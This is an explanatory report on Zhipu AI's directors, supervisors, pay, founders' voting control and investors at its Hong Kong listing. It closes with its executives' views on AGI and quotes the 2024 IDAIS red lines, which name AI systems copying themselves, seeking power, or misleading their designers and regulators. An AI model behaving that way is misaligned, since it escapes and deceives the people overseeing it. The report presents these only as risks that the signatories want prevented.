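# Zhipu AI's board, supervisors and senior management at its Hong Kong listing

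## Who held which office when Zhipu listed

Zhipu AI is a Beijing developer of large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that power chatbots and coding assistants. Its models are called GLM. The company was established on 11 June 2019 and grew out of research at Tsinghua University, as the financial news service Zhitongcaijing described in *Smart Spectrum Announced, “The World's First Big Model Stock” Is Here!* shortly before the listing. ("Smart Spectrum" is a machine translation of "Zhipu".) Company filings use other names. The Chinese name translates as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the Hong Kong listing uses Knowledge Atlas Technology, and the articles of association of June 2026, 智譜華章's *章程* (2026), give the English name as Z.AI Co., Ltd.

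On 26 March 2025 Zhipu converted from a limited liability company into a joint stock company, as a Chinese company must before it can sell H shares, which trade in Hong Kong. Trading began on 8 January 2026 under stock code 2513, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that the company sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each, and another 5.6 million in February when the underwriters exercised their option to buy more, raising HK$5.0 billion before costs. Revenue in 2025 was RMB724.3 million, more than double the 2024 figure, and the company lost RMB4.7 billion. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), published six months after the listing, sets out a sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each. That was nearly fourteen times the listing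 price and valued the existing shares at about HK$708 billion.

### The nine directors

Under Hong Kong's Listing Rules, directors are executive, non-executive or independent non-executive. Executive directors also work in the company's management, while non-executive directors do not and are often founders or investors' representatives. Independent non-executive directors must also satisfy the exchange that they have no overly close ties to the company or its main shareholders. Holding more than 1% of the shares counts against a candidate, as does a recent executive post at the company, a recent role with one of its professional advisers, a material interest in its business, or financial dependence on it. A listed company needs at least three independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board, and one of them must have accounting or financial expertise. Zhipu has the minimum,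 with three on a board of nine.

The names below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's announcement of 19 December 2025 and its *Notice of Board Meeting* (2026), dated 18 March, which list the same nine people in the same three groups. Most of the dates are approximate because they come from Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a stock data page of May 2026 that draws on S&P Global Market Intelligence and rounds each director's service to a tenth of a year.

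| Director | Kind of seat | Role at Zhipu | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Executive | Chairman; co-founder | About March 2025 |
| Zhang Peng | Executive | Chief executive and general manager; co-founder | 26 March 2025 |
| Zhang Xiaohan | Executive | Employee director | About March 2025 |
| Li Juanzi | Non-executive | Co-founder; audit committee member | Between May and December 2025 |
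| Li Jiaqing | Non-executive | None in management | About March 2025 |
| Wang Meng | Non-executive | None in management | About March 2025 |
| Yang Qiang | Independent | Audit committee member | By the listing |
| Xie Deren | Independent | Audit committee chairman | By the listing |
| Tang Ying | Independent | None in management | By the listing |

The December announcement described the three independent directors as "proposed". They were in office by March, and they must have taken their seats by the listing on 8 January, because the exchange requires a listing company to have at least three independent directors. Li Juanzi was a director by December 2025 and had served for less than a year in May 2026, so she joined after the conversion, while the company was preparing to list.

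Zhang Xiaohan holds the board seat reserved for an employee representative, although the company classes her as management. The June 2026 articles set aside one of the nine seats for this representative, and the shareholders' meeting plays no part in choosing who fills it. Simply Wall St lists her as both executive director and employee director.

A board resolution needs the votes of five of the nine directors, and the chairman has one vote like everyone else. The three executives and Li Juanzi hold four votes. The other five belong to the three independent directors and to Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng, who are both linked to investors. The founders and managers therefore need at least one outsider's vote to pass a resolution, and the outsiders could in principle pass one against them. Nothing suggests that the five have ever voted as a bloc, and directors whose firms invested in Zhipu may have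 little wish to.

### The chairman, the general manager and the "president"

Liu Debing, a co-founder with a doctorate, chairs the board. He signed both the December and the March announcements as "Executive Director and Chairman". Under the articles of 智譜華章, the directors elect the chairman by a majority of all directors, and the chairman also serves as the company's legal representative. This second role matters more than readers used to British or American companies may expect, because what a legal representative does in the company's name binds the company. If the board or the shareholders have limited his authority, the company cannot enforce that limit against an outsider who dealt with him in good faith. If he harms someone in the course of his duties, the company pays, and it can then seek to recover the money from him if he was at fault.

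His other formal powers are modest. He calls and chairs board meetings, chairs shareholders' meetings, checks that management carries out the board's resolutions, and does whatever else the board delegates to him. He must hold an extra board meeting within ten days if a third of the directors, the audit committee, or shareholders with a tenth of the votes ask for one. The three independent directors make up exactly a third of the board, so together they can require a meeting.

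Zhang Peng is both chief executive and general manager. The general manager runs daily operations, carries out the annual business and investment plans, drafts the internal structure, and hires all managers whom the board does not appoint. He also proposes candidates for deputy general manager and head of finance. The board makes those appointments and can also dismiss the general manager.

Simply Wall St lists Wang Shaolan as co-founder and deputy general manager, with service since June 2019. Press reports often call him Zhipu's president, which is misleading because in English it suggests the first or second person in the company. The title may describe his standing inside the company or translate a Chinese business title, but the articles of association create no such office. They provide for one general manager and several deputies. The general manager nominates the deputies, who assist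 him, and the board can remove them. Wang had no seat on the board when Zhipu listed, so he had no vote on the plans he helped to carry out.

He does count as senior management, because the articles define that group as the general manager, the deputy general managers, the head of finance, the board secretary, and anyone else whom the board expressly appoints to it. The definition is less kind to Tang Jie, the co-founder whom the same data page lists as chief scientist. A chief scientist is not on the list. Tang would belong to senior management only through an express appointment, and like Wang he was not a director. One of the best-known people at Zhipu therefore had, at the listing, neither a board vote nor an office that by itself carried an officer's legal duties. (His influence as a shareholder is a separate matter, and a much larger one.)

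### The independents and the committees

The three independent directors are Xie Deren, Yang Qiang and Tang Ying. Xie, a professor of accounting at Tsinghua, chairs the audit committee and has the accounting expertise that the exchange most plainly asks for. Yang is a computer scientist best known for his work on federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with its separate owners. He is the best placed of the three to question management about the technology. Tang is not on the audit committee.

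Xie's post creates a link to Zhipu, because the company's technology began at Tsinghua, where Li Juanzi is also a professor. Directors can share an employer and still pass the exchange's independence tests, which cover shareholdings, money and posts held at the company, and a large university has thousands of staff who have no obligations to one another. Still, two of the three audit committee members come from Tsinghua, which is relevant, along with the formal labels, to an investor judging how independent the committee is.

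The articles of June 2026 also provide for a nomination committee, a remuneration committee, and a committee on strategy and environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. All of them answer to the board, which writes their working rules. The Listing Rules partly determine who can sit on them. Independent directors must form the majority on the nomination and remuneration committees. One of them must chair the remuneration committee, while either an independent director or the chairman of the board may chair the nomination committee. Zhipu has only three independent directors, and a committee of three needs at least two of them, so any two such committees must share a member. Some of the people who check the accounts therefore also advise on pay and new directors. This is common in Hong Kong and perhaps unavoidable on a board of this make-up, but it gives very few people a good deal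 of responsibility.

### Did Zhipu have supervisors?

Chinese companies traditionally had a supervisory board alongside the board of directors. Supervisors monitored the directors and officers and could demand that they correct conduct that harmed the company, but had no role in management. Until July 2024, the law required every joint stock company to have a supervisory board of at least three people, and even a small limited liability company to have at least one supervisor. The revised Company Law, which took effect that month, allows a company to do without supervisors if an audit committee of directors takes over their powers.

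Article 133 of the June 2026 articles of association of Zhipu (智譜華章) gives the supervisors' statutory powers to an audit committee. An earlier version of the articles applied when Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026. The company had adopted that version on 28 June 2025, with effect from the listing date.

Two details suggest that the company had no supervisors under that earlier version either. Knowledge Atlas Technology's annual report for 2025 has a chapter headed "Directors and Senior Management", whereas Chinese companies with supervisors normally include them in the heading. Knowledge Atlas Technology also says that it made specific inquiries of all the directors to check compliance with its share-dealing code since the listing. It reports on employees with inside information too, but doesn't mention supervisors, who would be obvious people to ask.

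The employee director is better evidence that Zhipu had no supervisors when it listed. Under the revised law, a company with 300 or more employees must have an employee representative on its board unless it has a supervisory board on which employees are represented. Zhipu had 883 employees in the middle of 2025, so without a supervisory board it would have needed an employee director. Zhang Xiaohan, who held that position, had been on the board since about March 2025. This is not conclusive, since a company may have an employee director even when the law does not require one, but the evidence as a whole makes it very likely that Zhipu had no supervisors at listing. It must have had at least one in its early years, because the law in 2019 required one, and the office probably lapsed either at the conversion in March 2025 or when the new articles took effect.

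### A founder on the monitoring body

If that is right, Xie Deren, Yang Qiang and Li Juanzi were responsible for overseeing Zhipu's directors. Under the June 2026 articles, the committee can ask the board to call a shareholders' meeting, and can call and chair the meeting itself if the board refuses or doesn't respond within ten days. It can also put proposals to shareholders. The internal auditors must report serious problems directly to the committee, and every director must give it truthful information. A shareholder who has held at least 1% of the company for 180 days can ask the committee in writing to sue a director or officer who has caused the company a loss by breaking the law or the articles.

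The rules allow Li to sit on the audit committee. Hong Kong requires every member to be a non-executive director, with an independent majority and an independent chair. The Company Law requires more than half of the members to hold no other office in the company and to have no relationship with it that could affect their judgement. Xie and Yang, two of the three members, satisfy both majority requirements, and together they can outvote Li.

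If they disagree or one of them is absent, a lone independent can do nothing without the founder, because the law requires a majority of all the members, which means two votes. Li is a former colleague of the people she monitors, and she is also party to an April 2023 agreement that Knowledge Atlas Technology explained in July. Under it, she, Liu Debing, Zhang Peng, Tang Jie and others act together when they use their rights as shareholders. The agreement does not cover her votes as a director. But if the committee called a shareholders' meeting to remove Liu, Li would have to vote her shares in concert with him, even though she had helped to call the meeting as a committee member.

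The board also chooses the members of the committee that monitors it, whereas shareholders and employees would have elected members of a separate supervisory board. However, critics of the old system often found supervisors ineffectual and absent when decisions were made, while audit committee members sit on the board and see its papers. Under the articles, if the committee refuses a shareholder's request to sue, or does nothing for 30 days, that shareholder can go to court in their own name on the company's behalf. A founder's vote could therefore delay such a case by a month but not stop it. On balance, the independent majority is an adequate safeguard against ordinary failings in the accounts, but a rather weak one against the founders as a group.

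### What the executives earned

Pay differed more than the titles suggest. For 2025, Simply Wall St puts total pay at RMB157.1 million for Liu Debing, RMB68.4 million for Zhang Peng, RMB3.3 million for Wang Shaolan and RMB2.6 million for Zhang Xiaohan. Wang, supposedly the president, earned about a twentieth as much as Zhang Peng, the chief executive.

Salary made up only 3.4% of Zhang Peng's total, or about RMB2.3 million. The rest was bonuses, which include company shares and options. His total pay in 2024 was about RMB3 million, so almost all of the increase in the last year before the listing came from bonuses. Share awards are counted at an accounting value, which can differ greatly from what the recipient eventually gets, and neither man received his full total in cash. The company's general and administrative expenses also rose, from RMB133.6 million in 2024 to RMB505.4 million in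 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology, though they cover far more than the two men's pay.

The chairman's total pay was 2.3 times the chief executive's, even though the articles give the chief executive most of the daily work. Liu may do much more in management than his listed powers suggest, as the word "executive" in his title implies, or the figure may reflect a single large award for earlier years. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right. Under the June 2026 articles, shareholders set directors' pay by ordinary resolution, while the board sets the pay of the general manager and the other officers.

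### After the listing

The same nine directors were on the board in March 2026, and Simply Wall St still listed them in May, with Wang Shaolan as deputy general manager and Tang Jie as chief scientist. It also listed two recent appointments, Xiao Lei as board secretary, who prepares meetings and handles disclosure to investors, and Cheng Ching Kit as company secretary. The articles of June 2026 kept the board at nine seats, with one for an employee and three for independents. Directors serve three-year terms, and anyone who joins midway serves only until the whole board's term ends. If the current term began with the conversion, all nine seats, including those of the independents who joined later, come up for renewal around March 2028.

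## Who controlled the votes

Shareholders elect eight of Zhipu's nine directors and can remove them, so whoever can win a vote at the shareholders' meeting controls the company. Every share carries one vote, whether it is an H share or an unlisted share, which trades on no exchange. Zhipu has no founders' shares with extra votes, which many technology companies use to keep their founders in charge. The man with the most votes owns very little of the company in his own name, so the share register can be misleading at first glance.

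### From the share register to the founders' block

Article 21 of Zhipu AI's June 2026 articles of association lists the company's 47 shareholders at its conversion to a joint-stock company in March 2025. Tang Jie held 7.41%, Li Juanzi 0.93%, Liu Debing, the chairman, 0.26%, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive, 0.11%. Three limited partnerships together held 28.04%.

In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership owns, while the limited partners share in the profits. Liu is the general partner of all three partnerships, so he votes their shares. Beijing Lianpai is close to a personal holding company. When Zhipu was founded, Liu had about 92.7% of it, and Wang Shaolan, now deputy general manager, had about 4.2%. The other two, Zhuhai Hengqin Huihui and Zhuhai Hengqin Zhideng, hold shares for staff. Huihui had 426 limited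 partners by the end of 2025, all current or former employees.

| Holder | At conversion | Shares at listing | At listing | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai Hengqin Huihui | 10.90% | 39,482,710 | 8.97% | Liu Debing |
| Beijing Lianpai | 9.63% | 34,038,390 | 7.73% | Liu Debing |
| Zhuhai Hengqin Zhideng | 7.51% | 27,196,330 | 6.18% | Liu Debing |
| Tang Jie | 7.41% | 26,835,330 | 6.10% | Tang Jie |
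| Li Juanzi | 0.93% | 3,367,760 | 0.76% | Li Juanzi |
| Liu Debing | 0.26% | 925,150 | 0.21% | Liu Debing |
| Xu Bin | 0.22% | 799,040 | 0.18% | Xu Bin |
| Zhang Peng | 0.11% | 399,520 | 0.09% | Zhang Peng |
| Total | 36.96% | 133,044,230 | 30.22% | |

The share numbers at listing differ from those at the conversion because Lianpai sold the equivalent of 858,400 post-split shares to two investment funds in August 2025, and Zhipu split each share into ten just before it listed. The percentages fell partly because of that sale and partly because Zhipu issued new shares, first to investors in May 2025 and then to the public.

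These eight holders, who include Xu Bin, a co-founder with no board seat, are the parties to the April 2023 voting agreement. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology's July placing notice, the agreement lasts for as long as any of them holds or controls shares. The notice gives no rule for settling disagreements among them. Liu would have a strong position in a disagreement because he casts 101.6 million of the group's 133.0 million votes, or 76%.

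Under Hong Kong's Listing Rules, a group that controls 30% or more of the votes is a controlling shareholder. The group's eight members, including Tang, together controlled 30.22% on 8 January, so all of them counted as controlling shareholders. Four weeks later the underwriters took up their extra shares, which cut the group to 29.84% without any of its members selling. By July the company was calling them its "Single Largest Group of Shareholders". The new label makes little difference to who wins a vote, but if the group bought enough shares to get back to 30%, Hong Kong's takeover code would normally oblige them to bid for the whole company.

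Voting power also differed from economic stake. If each partner's share of the profits matches his partnership interest, Liu had an economic stake of roughly 12.5% at listing but controlled 23.1% of the votes. Zhang Peng's interests in the two staff partnerships brought his economic stake to about 2.3%, but he controlled less than 0.1% of the votes.

### Where the 20.82% figure comes from

The market data service etnet (2026) lists Liu with 91,640,723 shares at listing, or 20.82% of the company, and Tang Jie separately with 6.10%. Liu's 0.21% and 20.82% differ because disclosure law attributes to a person the shares held by entities he controls, known as a deemed interest.

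The etnet figure of 91,640,723 shares is labelled "non-H" and leaves out the H shares Liu controlled. The three partnerships held 100,717,430 shares and Liu held 925,150 himself, for a total of 101,642,580. The founders' group had converted 10,001,857 of its shares into H shares. Subtracting those from the total leaves exactly the etnet figure, so the H shares must all have belonged to the partnerships.

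Including the H shares, Liu controlled 23.09% of the votes. Adding the other four founders' shares gives the 30.22% covered by the voting agreement. Hong Kong's disclosure law treats each party to such an agreement as interested in all the others' shares, so Zhang Peng, with 0.09% of his own, also has a deemed interest of 30.22%. These interests overlap, so adding them would count the same shares several times. For predicting a vote at listing, 30.22% is the right figure, and 20.82% understates the founders' power by almost a third.

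### What the block could win

An ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes represented at the meeting, and a special resolution needs at least two-thirds. A block of shares can therefore pass an ordinary resolution alone if turnout (the proportion of all shares represented at the meeting) is less than twice the block's percentage of all shares. It can defeat a special resolution alone if turnout is less than three times that percentage.

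The table applies this to the reported 20.82% and to the whole founders' group. The February total comes from Knowledge Atlas Technology's notice on the underwriters' option, and the July total assumes that the company sold all 19,780,000 shares in the placing.

| Date and total shares | Block | Proportion of votes | Passes an ordinary resolution alone if turnout is below | Defeats a special resolution if turnout is below |
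|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing: 440,230,190 | Reported for Liu | 20.82% | 41.6% | 62.4% |
| | Founders' group | 30.22% | 60.4% | 90.7% |
| February 2026: 445,843,090 | Reported for Liu | 20.55% | 41.1% | 61.7% |
| | Founders' group | 29.84% | 59.7% | 89.5% |
| July 2026: 465,623,090 | Reported for Liu | 19.68% | 39.4% | 59.0% |
| | Founders' group | 28.57% | 57.1% | 85.7% |

It is realistic to assume the block stays constant through 2026, because the articles bar anyone from transferring shares issued before the public offering until 8 January 2027, a year after the listing. After that, directors and senior managers may sell no more than a quarter of their shares each year. Tang Jie is not a director, so that limit does not apply to him unless the board has formally made him a senior manager or he has given a separate undertaking.

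If 70% of the shares had been represented at a meeting on the day of the listing, there would have been 308.2 million votes. The founders held 133.0 million, more than the third (102.7 million) needed to block a special resolution. To pass an ordinary resolution, they would have needed another 21.1 million votes. Legend Capital, a large investor with 27.1 million, could have provided these alone.

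Turnout is unlikely to be low enough for the founders to routinely pass resolutions alone. New investors in the public offering held only 8.5% of the company at listing. Almost all the other outside shares belonged to funds and companies that had invested earlier, and professional investors have good reason to vote on important matters. The founders' veto is much more secure. To overcome it at listing, outsiders would have had to vote about 87% of their shares, all the same way.

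The veto covers decisions that need a special resolution. Under Article 85, these include changing the company's capital, merging it, selling it, winding it up, changing its main business, amending the articles, and buying or selling assets worth more than 30% of the company's total assets within a year. Shareholders can also decide, by ordinary resolution, that another matter is important enough to need a two-thirds majority.

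Under article 84, appointing or removing a director takes only an ordinary resolution, but article 85 requires a special resolution for "changing the composition of the board". These rules could conflict, because replacing a director in a sense changes the board's composition. The more natural reading is that article 85 covers the number and kinds of seats, since otherwise article 84 would cover almost nothing. On that reading, the founders have no veto over the removal of Liu or Zhang Peng. Outside shareholders could remove either director by outvoting the founders, which at listing required a little over 43% of all outside shares.

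The block also loses its votes where the founders have a personal interest, because shareholders connected to a transaction can't vote on it. The transaction then needs a majority of the other shareholders' votes. On major matters affecting small investors, the company must count and publish those investors' votes separately.

The board can dilute existing shareholders by issuing new shares. At the annual meeting of 22 June 2026, it had authority to issue shares equal to 20% of the total, and the July placing used less than a quarter of that allowance. If the board issued the rest and the founders bought none, their group's share would fall to about 24.9%. The group could then defeat a special resolution on its own only if turnout was below about 75%.

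### The outside investors

Before the listing, outside investors put more than RMB8.3 billion into Zhipu over eight rounds. The percentages below are from the time of the conversion and combine the entities in article 21 that belong to the same investor. If a holder neither bought nor sold shares after the conversion, its stake at listing was about 82% as large as the one shown.

| Type | Main holders at conversion |
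|---|---|
| Technology companies | Meituan 4.75%, Ant Group 4.44%, Tencent 1.92%, an Alibaba-linked company 1.87% |
| Venture funds | Legend Capital 6.69%, two funds controlled by Ye Xiaobin 4.81%, Qiming 2.77%, Fortune Capital 2.43% |
| State-backed funds | Haihe Fuxin Youda (Tianjin) 4.33%, Zhongguancun Science City 2.28%, Daxing Industrial Fund 1.37%, Beijing's AI fund 1.28% |
| Tsinghua-linked | Huakong Technology Transfer 4.29% |
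| Foreign and offshore funds | Capital Today 3.13%, Saudi Aramco's Prosperity7 1.37% |

The categories overlap. China's national social security fund supplied about 98% of the money in one of Legend's three funds, and a Hunan provincial body ultimately controls Fortune Capital. Two investment funds that share a name with Huakong Technology Transfer hold another 2.29%, but an investor called Zhang Yang controls them, not Tsinghua. More state money arrived after the conversion. In May 2025 a fund financed mainly by Shanghai's Pudong district invested RMB500 million, and one controlled by the city of Zhuhai converted RMB500 million of loans into shares.

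No outside investor held nearly as many votes as the founders combined. At listing, according to etnet, Legend held 6.16%, Meituan 3.91% and Ant 3.65%. Shareholders need 10% of the votes to demand a shareholders' meeting. If the board refuses or doesn't reply within ten days, they can ask the audit committee to call the meeting. If the committee doesn't do so within five days, they can call it themselves, provided they have held their 10% for 90 days in a row. Legend and Meituan together had 10.07% at listing, but the underwriters' option reduced this to 9.94%, so they would now need a third investor to start the process. Shareholders need only 1% to put a proposal to a meeting that is already going ahead.

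### The investors' directors

Legend Capital nominated Li Jiaqing to Zhipu's board under a right it had obtained as an investor. He has worked at Legend since 2001 and is now its president, according to the draft listing document of ESWIN Computing, a chip designer on whose board he also sits. The same document gives February 2023 as the start of his Zhipu directorship, two years before the conversion.

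It is less clear who nominated Wang Meng, the other director linked to an investor. Hong Kong's rules for technology listings required Zhipu to have substantial backing from experienced, independent investors, and it relied on Legend, Meituan and Qiming to meet this requirement. Zhipu had to disclose any ties between these investors and its directors, and it declared only Legend's nomination of Li. Meituan and Qiming are therefore unlikely to have nominated Wang, which leaves several dozen other shareholders who could have.

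Zhipu's early investors had the right to nominate a director, along with the usual venture capital rights: first claim on the proceeds if the company was liquidated, protection against dilution, first refusal on share sales, access to information, and the right to make the company buy back their shares. Under an agreement of 27 June 2025, the buy-back right ended just before Zhipu applied to list, and would have come back into force if the application had failed or the listing had taken more than a year. The other rights ended immediately before trading began.

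Li remained a director, but Legend no longer had the power to appoint someone to his seat. When the board's term ends, Legend can propose Li or someone else, but its candidate will need an ordinary resolution like any other, which in practice probably means the founders' support. An investors' director who wants another term therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the people he is supposed to check, which he didn't have when his firm could appoint him.

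### Could Tang Jie owe a director's duties?

Tang Jie was not a director, but he could still owe a director's duties of loyalty and diligence under article 44 of 智譜華章's articles of association. The article extends these duties to any controlling shareholder or "actual controller" who is not a director but in fact conducts the company's affairs. Loyalty means not using the position for personal gain at the company's expense, and diligence means taking reasonable care in the company's interests.

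The revised Company Law has imposed the same duty directly since July 2024, and a company cannot opt out through its articles. The duty therefore applied whichever version of the articles was in force at listing.

The first condition is that Tang must be a controller. His own 6.10% would hardly be enough, but the Company Law's test is whether a shareholder's votes can significantly influence resolutions, and he votes as part of a block that can defeat almost any special resolution. Chinese regulators often treat the parties to this kind of agreement as joint controllers. The block's share of the votes later fell below 30%, but that matters little here because the 30% threshold comes from Hong Kong's Listing Rules.

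The second condition is harder to judge. A chief scientist who advises, or who runs a research team under the general manager's authority, is doing a senior employee's job. If he instead decides which models the company builds and how it spends its computing budget, and the managers carry out his decisions, he is conducting its affairs in what seems to be the sense of article 44. A court would want evidence of who made particular decisions, because his title alone doesn't show this.

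Under a separate rule in the same article, a controlling shareholder who instructs a director or officer to do something that harms the company or its shareholders is jointly liable with that person. This rule would apply even if Tang took no part in running the company. Shareholders could enforce it themselves, because article 40 lets anyone who has held 1% for the usual 180 days sue a person who infringes the company's rights, even if that person holds no office.

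## What Zhang Peng and Tang Jie have said about AGI and its risks

Tang Jie's letters to staff set out his hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across all cognitive tasks. The letters are also some of the best public evidence of who decides what Zhipu builds, which largely determines whether Tang in fact runs the company. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, has given his views mostly in interviews. In 2024 each man signed an international statement warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

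### Zhang Peng's path to chief executive

Zhang entered Tsinghua University in 1998 and earned his bachelor's and master's degrees there in computer science. He received his doctorate in 2018, according to Tech Buzz China's researcher profile *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026). In 2019 he founded Zhipu with Wang Shaolan and others to build on the work of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, and he has been chief executive since.

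The same profile credits Zhang with leading the development of GLM. He ran the company that built and sold the models, but Tang led the research group behind them. Zhang mainly decides how to turn research into a business, within the plans the board approves. TIME's *Zhang Peng* (2026), for example, describes Zhipu speeding up its move to Chinese-made chips under his leadership.

Zhang Peng doesn't seem to believe in any single route to AGI. Fang Sanwen, founder of the investors' website Xueqiu, asked him whether computing power, data or algorithms held AI back most. According to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang replied that the answer changes over time. People first expected better algorithms to lead straight to AGI. As models grew, they worried that the internet would run out of usable text.

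### Zhang on superintelligence by 2030

Zhang made his best-known forecast on 30 September 2025, the day Zhipu released GLM-4.6. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that artificial superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reported that Zhang thought the concept too vague to pin to a date. The Mainstream's *Zhipu AI CEO Says Superintelligent AI by 2030 May Surpass Humans* printed a longer quotation, in which he said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects. This commits him to very little, because computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s.

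The remark changed as others reported it. AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, published an article about a "bold prediction" by Zhipu's chief executive that better model designs, more computing power and self-improving systems could converge within five years. The article appears to be based on the same remark. In the English version of VOI's Indonesian story *Zhipu AI China*, Zhang calls breast milk too vague a concept for a definite timeline, because ASI, the English abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, is also the Indonesian abbreviation for breast milk. The AI CERTs version is worse than this harmless mistake, which nobody could believe, because a reader could easily quote it as Zhang's opinion.

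Before the listing, Zhang was asked on a Chinese podcast to choose between a company that achieves AGI and one that just makes a lot of profit. According to TIME, he chose AGI without hesitation and called the pursuit a marathon that nobody could finish quickly. He was speaking for himself, but the answer also encouraged investors to be patient, which was convenient for a chief executive about to sell shares in a company with heavy losses.

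### The red lines Zhang signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. Zhang signed the statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists him as founder and chief executive of Zhipu.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed five limits:

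- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- None should act to increase its own power unduly.
- None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
- None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

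The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within these limits. They also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A third of Zhipu's research and development spending in 2025 would have been about RMB1.06 billion.

Zhang Peng's signature is good evidence that he accepted the main warning, but not that he agreed with every clause. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the same text yet argued that month for spending at least 10 or 15% on safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. The newsletter described Zhang Peng's signature as notable because he had not previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced models. It also pointed out that signing committed Zhipu to no concrete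 safety measures.

Neither Zhang nor Tang is listed as a signatory of IDAIS's July 2025 Shanghai statement on AI systems that deceive people. This doesn't necessarily mean they had lost interest. People miss meetings for many reasons, and a year later Tang made safety one of four priorities for Zhipu's research. The company had also been among the first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Both men work mainly in Chinese, so a foreign reader can infer little about their views from the shortage of English quotations about catastrophe.

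### Tang Jie and the GLM models

Tang is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua. He became known for AMiner, an academic search system that began in 2006. It gathers papers from across the web, identifies who wrote each one, and maps the links among people, papers and topics. Li Juanzi, now a Zhipu director, worked on it with him.

He later led WuDao, a project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to build very large models. WuDao 2.0, which the academy presented in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had.

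The first GLM paper, from March 2021, combined the training methods of OpenAI's GPT models and Google's BERT. GPT models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, which is good practice for writing. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which is better practice for understanding. During GLM's training, a program removes random spans from a text, and the model uses all the remaining text, on both sides of each gap, to fill the gap one word at a time.

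Suppose the sentence is "The committee met on Tuesday to approve the budget", and the program has removed "on Tuesday to approve". The model receives "The committee met" and "the budget". It predicts "on", uses that to help predict "Tuesday", and continues until the gap is full. Filling a long gap that runs to the end of the text is the same as ordinary writing, so a single model can learn both to fill gaps and to write.

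Tang is listed last of the paper's seven authors, where computer scientists usually put the head of the laboratory. He is also last on the 2022 paper about GLM-130B, an openly released model with 130 billion parameters, on which Zhang Peng is third from last. The order suggests that Tang led the group, but it doesn't show who had the idea.

The models have since grown. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, had 355 billion parameters, and GLM-5, released in February 2026, had 744 billion, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, was no larger than GLM-5.2. The company's engineers had instead spent a month giving it more practice at long tasks, which raised the proportion it completed in the company's own coding test by more than half.

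### Tang's letters and the direction of research

On 8 January 2026, the day of the listing, Tang told staff that GLM-5 would launch soon. He also announced X-Lab, a new division for unconventional research into model designs and "new cognitive paradigms", as TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company* (2026) reported. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026) reported that GLM-5 would come from further scaling and new techniques.

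In his letter of 11 July, Tang went further, writing that Zhipu would spend the next two years on a "Touch High" plan aimed at the next stage of AGI while the rest of the industry hurried to make money from AI. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". For safety research, Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings lead to its decisions. The two years apply to the investment plan, and Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026), the fullest English account of the letter, gives no date for AGI itself.

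That headline misleadingly suggests that Zhipu raised the money for Tang, when the company sold new shares and kept the proceeds. The Chinese original probably had a break before his name, to introduce a quotation. In the same account, Tang challenges the physical and algorithmic limits "of current technology", whereas in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* he wants to challenge "the limits of physics and algorithms", a much larger ambition. The Standard also calls the plan a pivot, but Tang presented it as the latest in twenty years of similar choices, starting with AMiner, though he had his own reasons to tell the story that way. He dated Zhipu's bet on GLM-130B to a year and a half before ChatGPT, which can only refer to early work, because the model came out in August 2022 and ChatGPT that November.

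Zhipu announced on 13 July, two days after Tang's letter, that it had completed its share placing. The HK$31.4 billion it raised would pay for about six years of research at the early 2026 rate of spending. Tang addressed the letter to employees, but it reached the press within days, and investors had reason to read it.

The best sign of Tang's influence is the outlook section of the company's interim results, released at the end of August. It covers long tasks, autonomous systems, "fully self-training" and governance, the same four subjects as Tang's letter. The board issued the results, and Tang is not a director. The directors may have agreed the plan before he wrote to staff, so the match doesn't prove that he decides alone. Still, these letters would be a good starting point for a shareholder who wanted to show that Tang conducts the company's affairs and so owes it a director's duties.

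### American competitors and open models

Tang has been franker than his company about the competition. On 10 January 2026, two days after the listing, he told AGI-Next, a meeting of AI researchers in Beijing, that the gap between American and Chinese models might be growing. Some people thought China's open models had overtaken America's, he said, but that comparison left out much of the American work because it was closed. This was a personal view that did not help Zhipu's share price, which makes it more credible than most.

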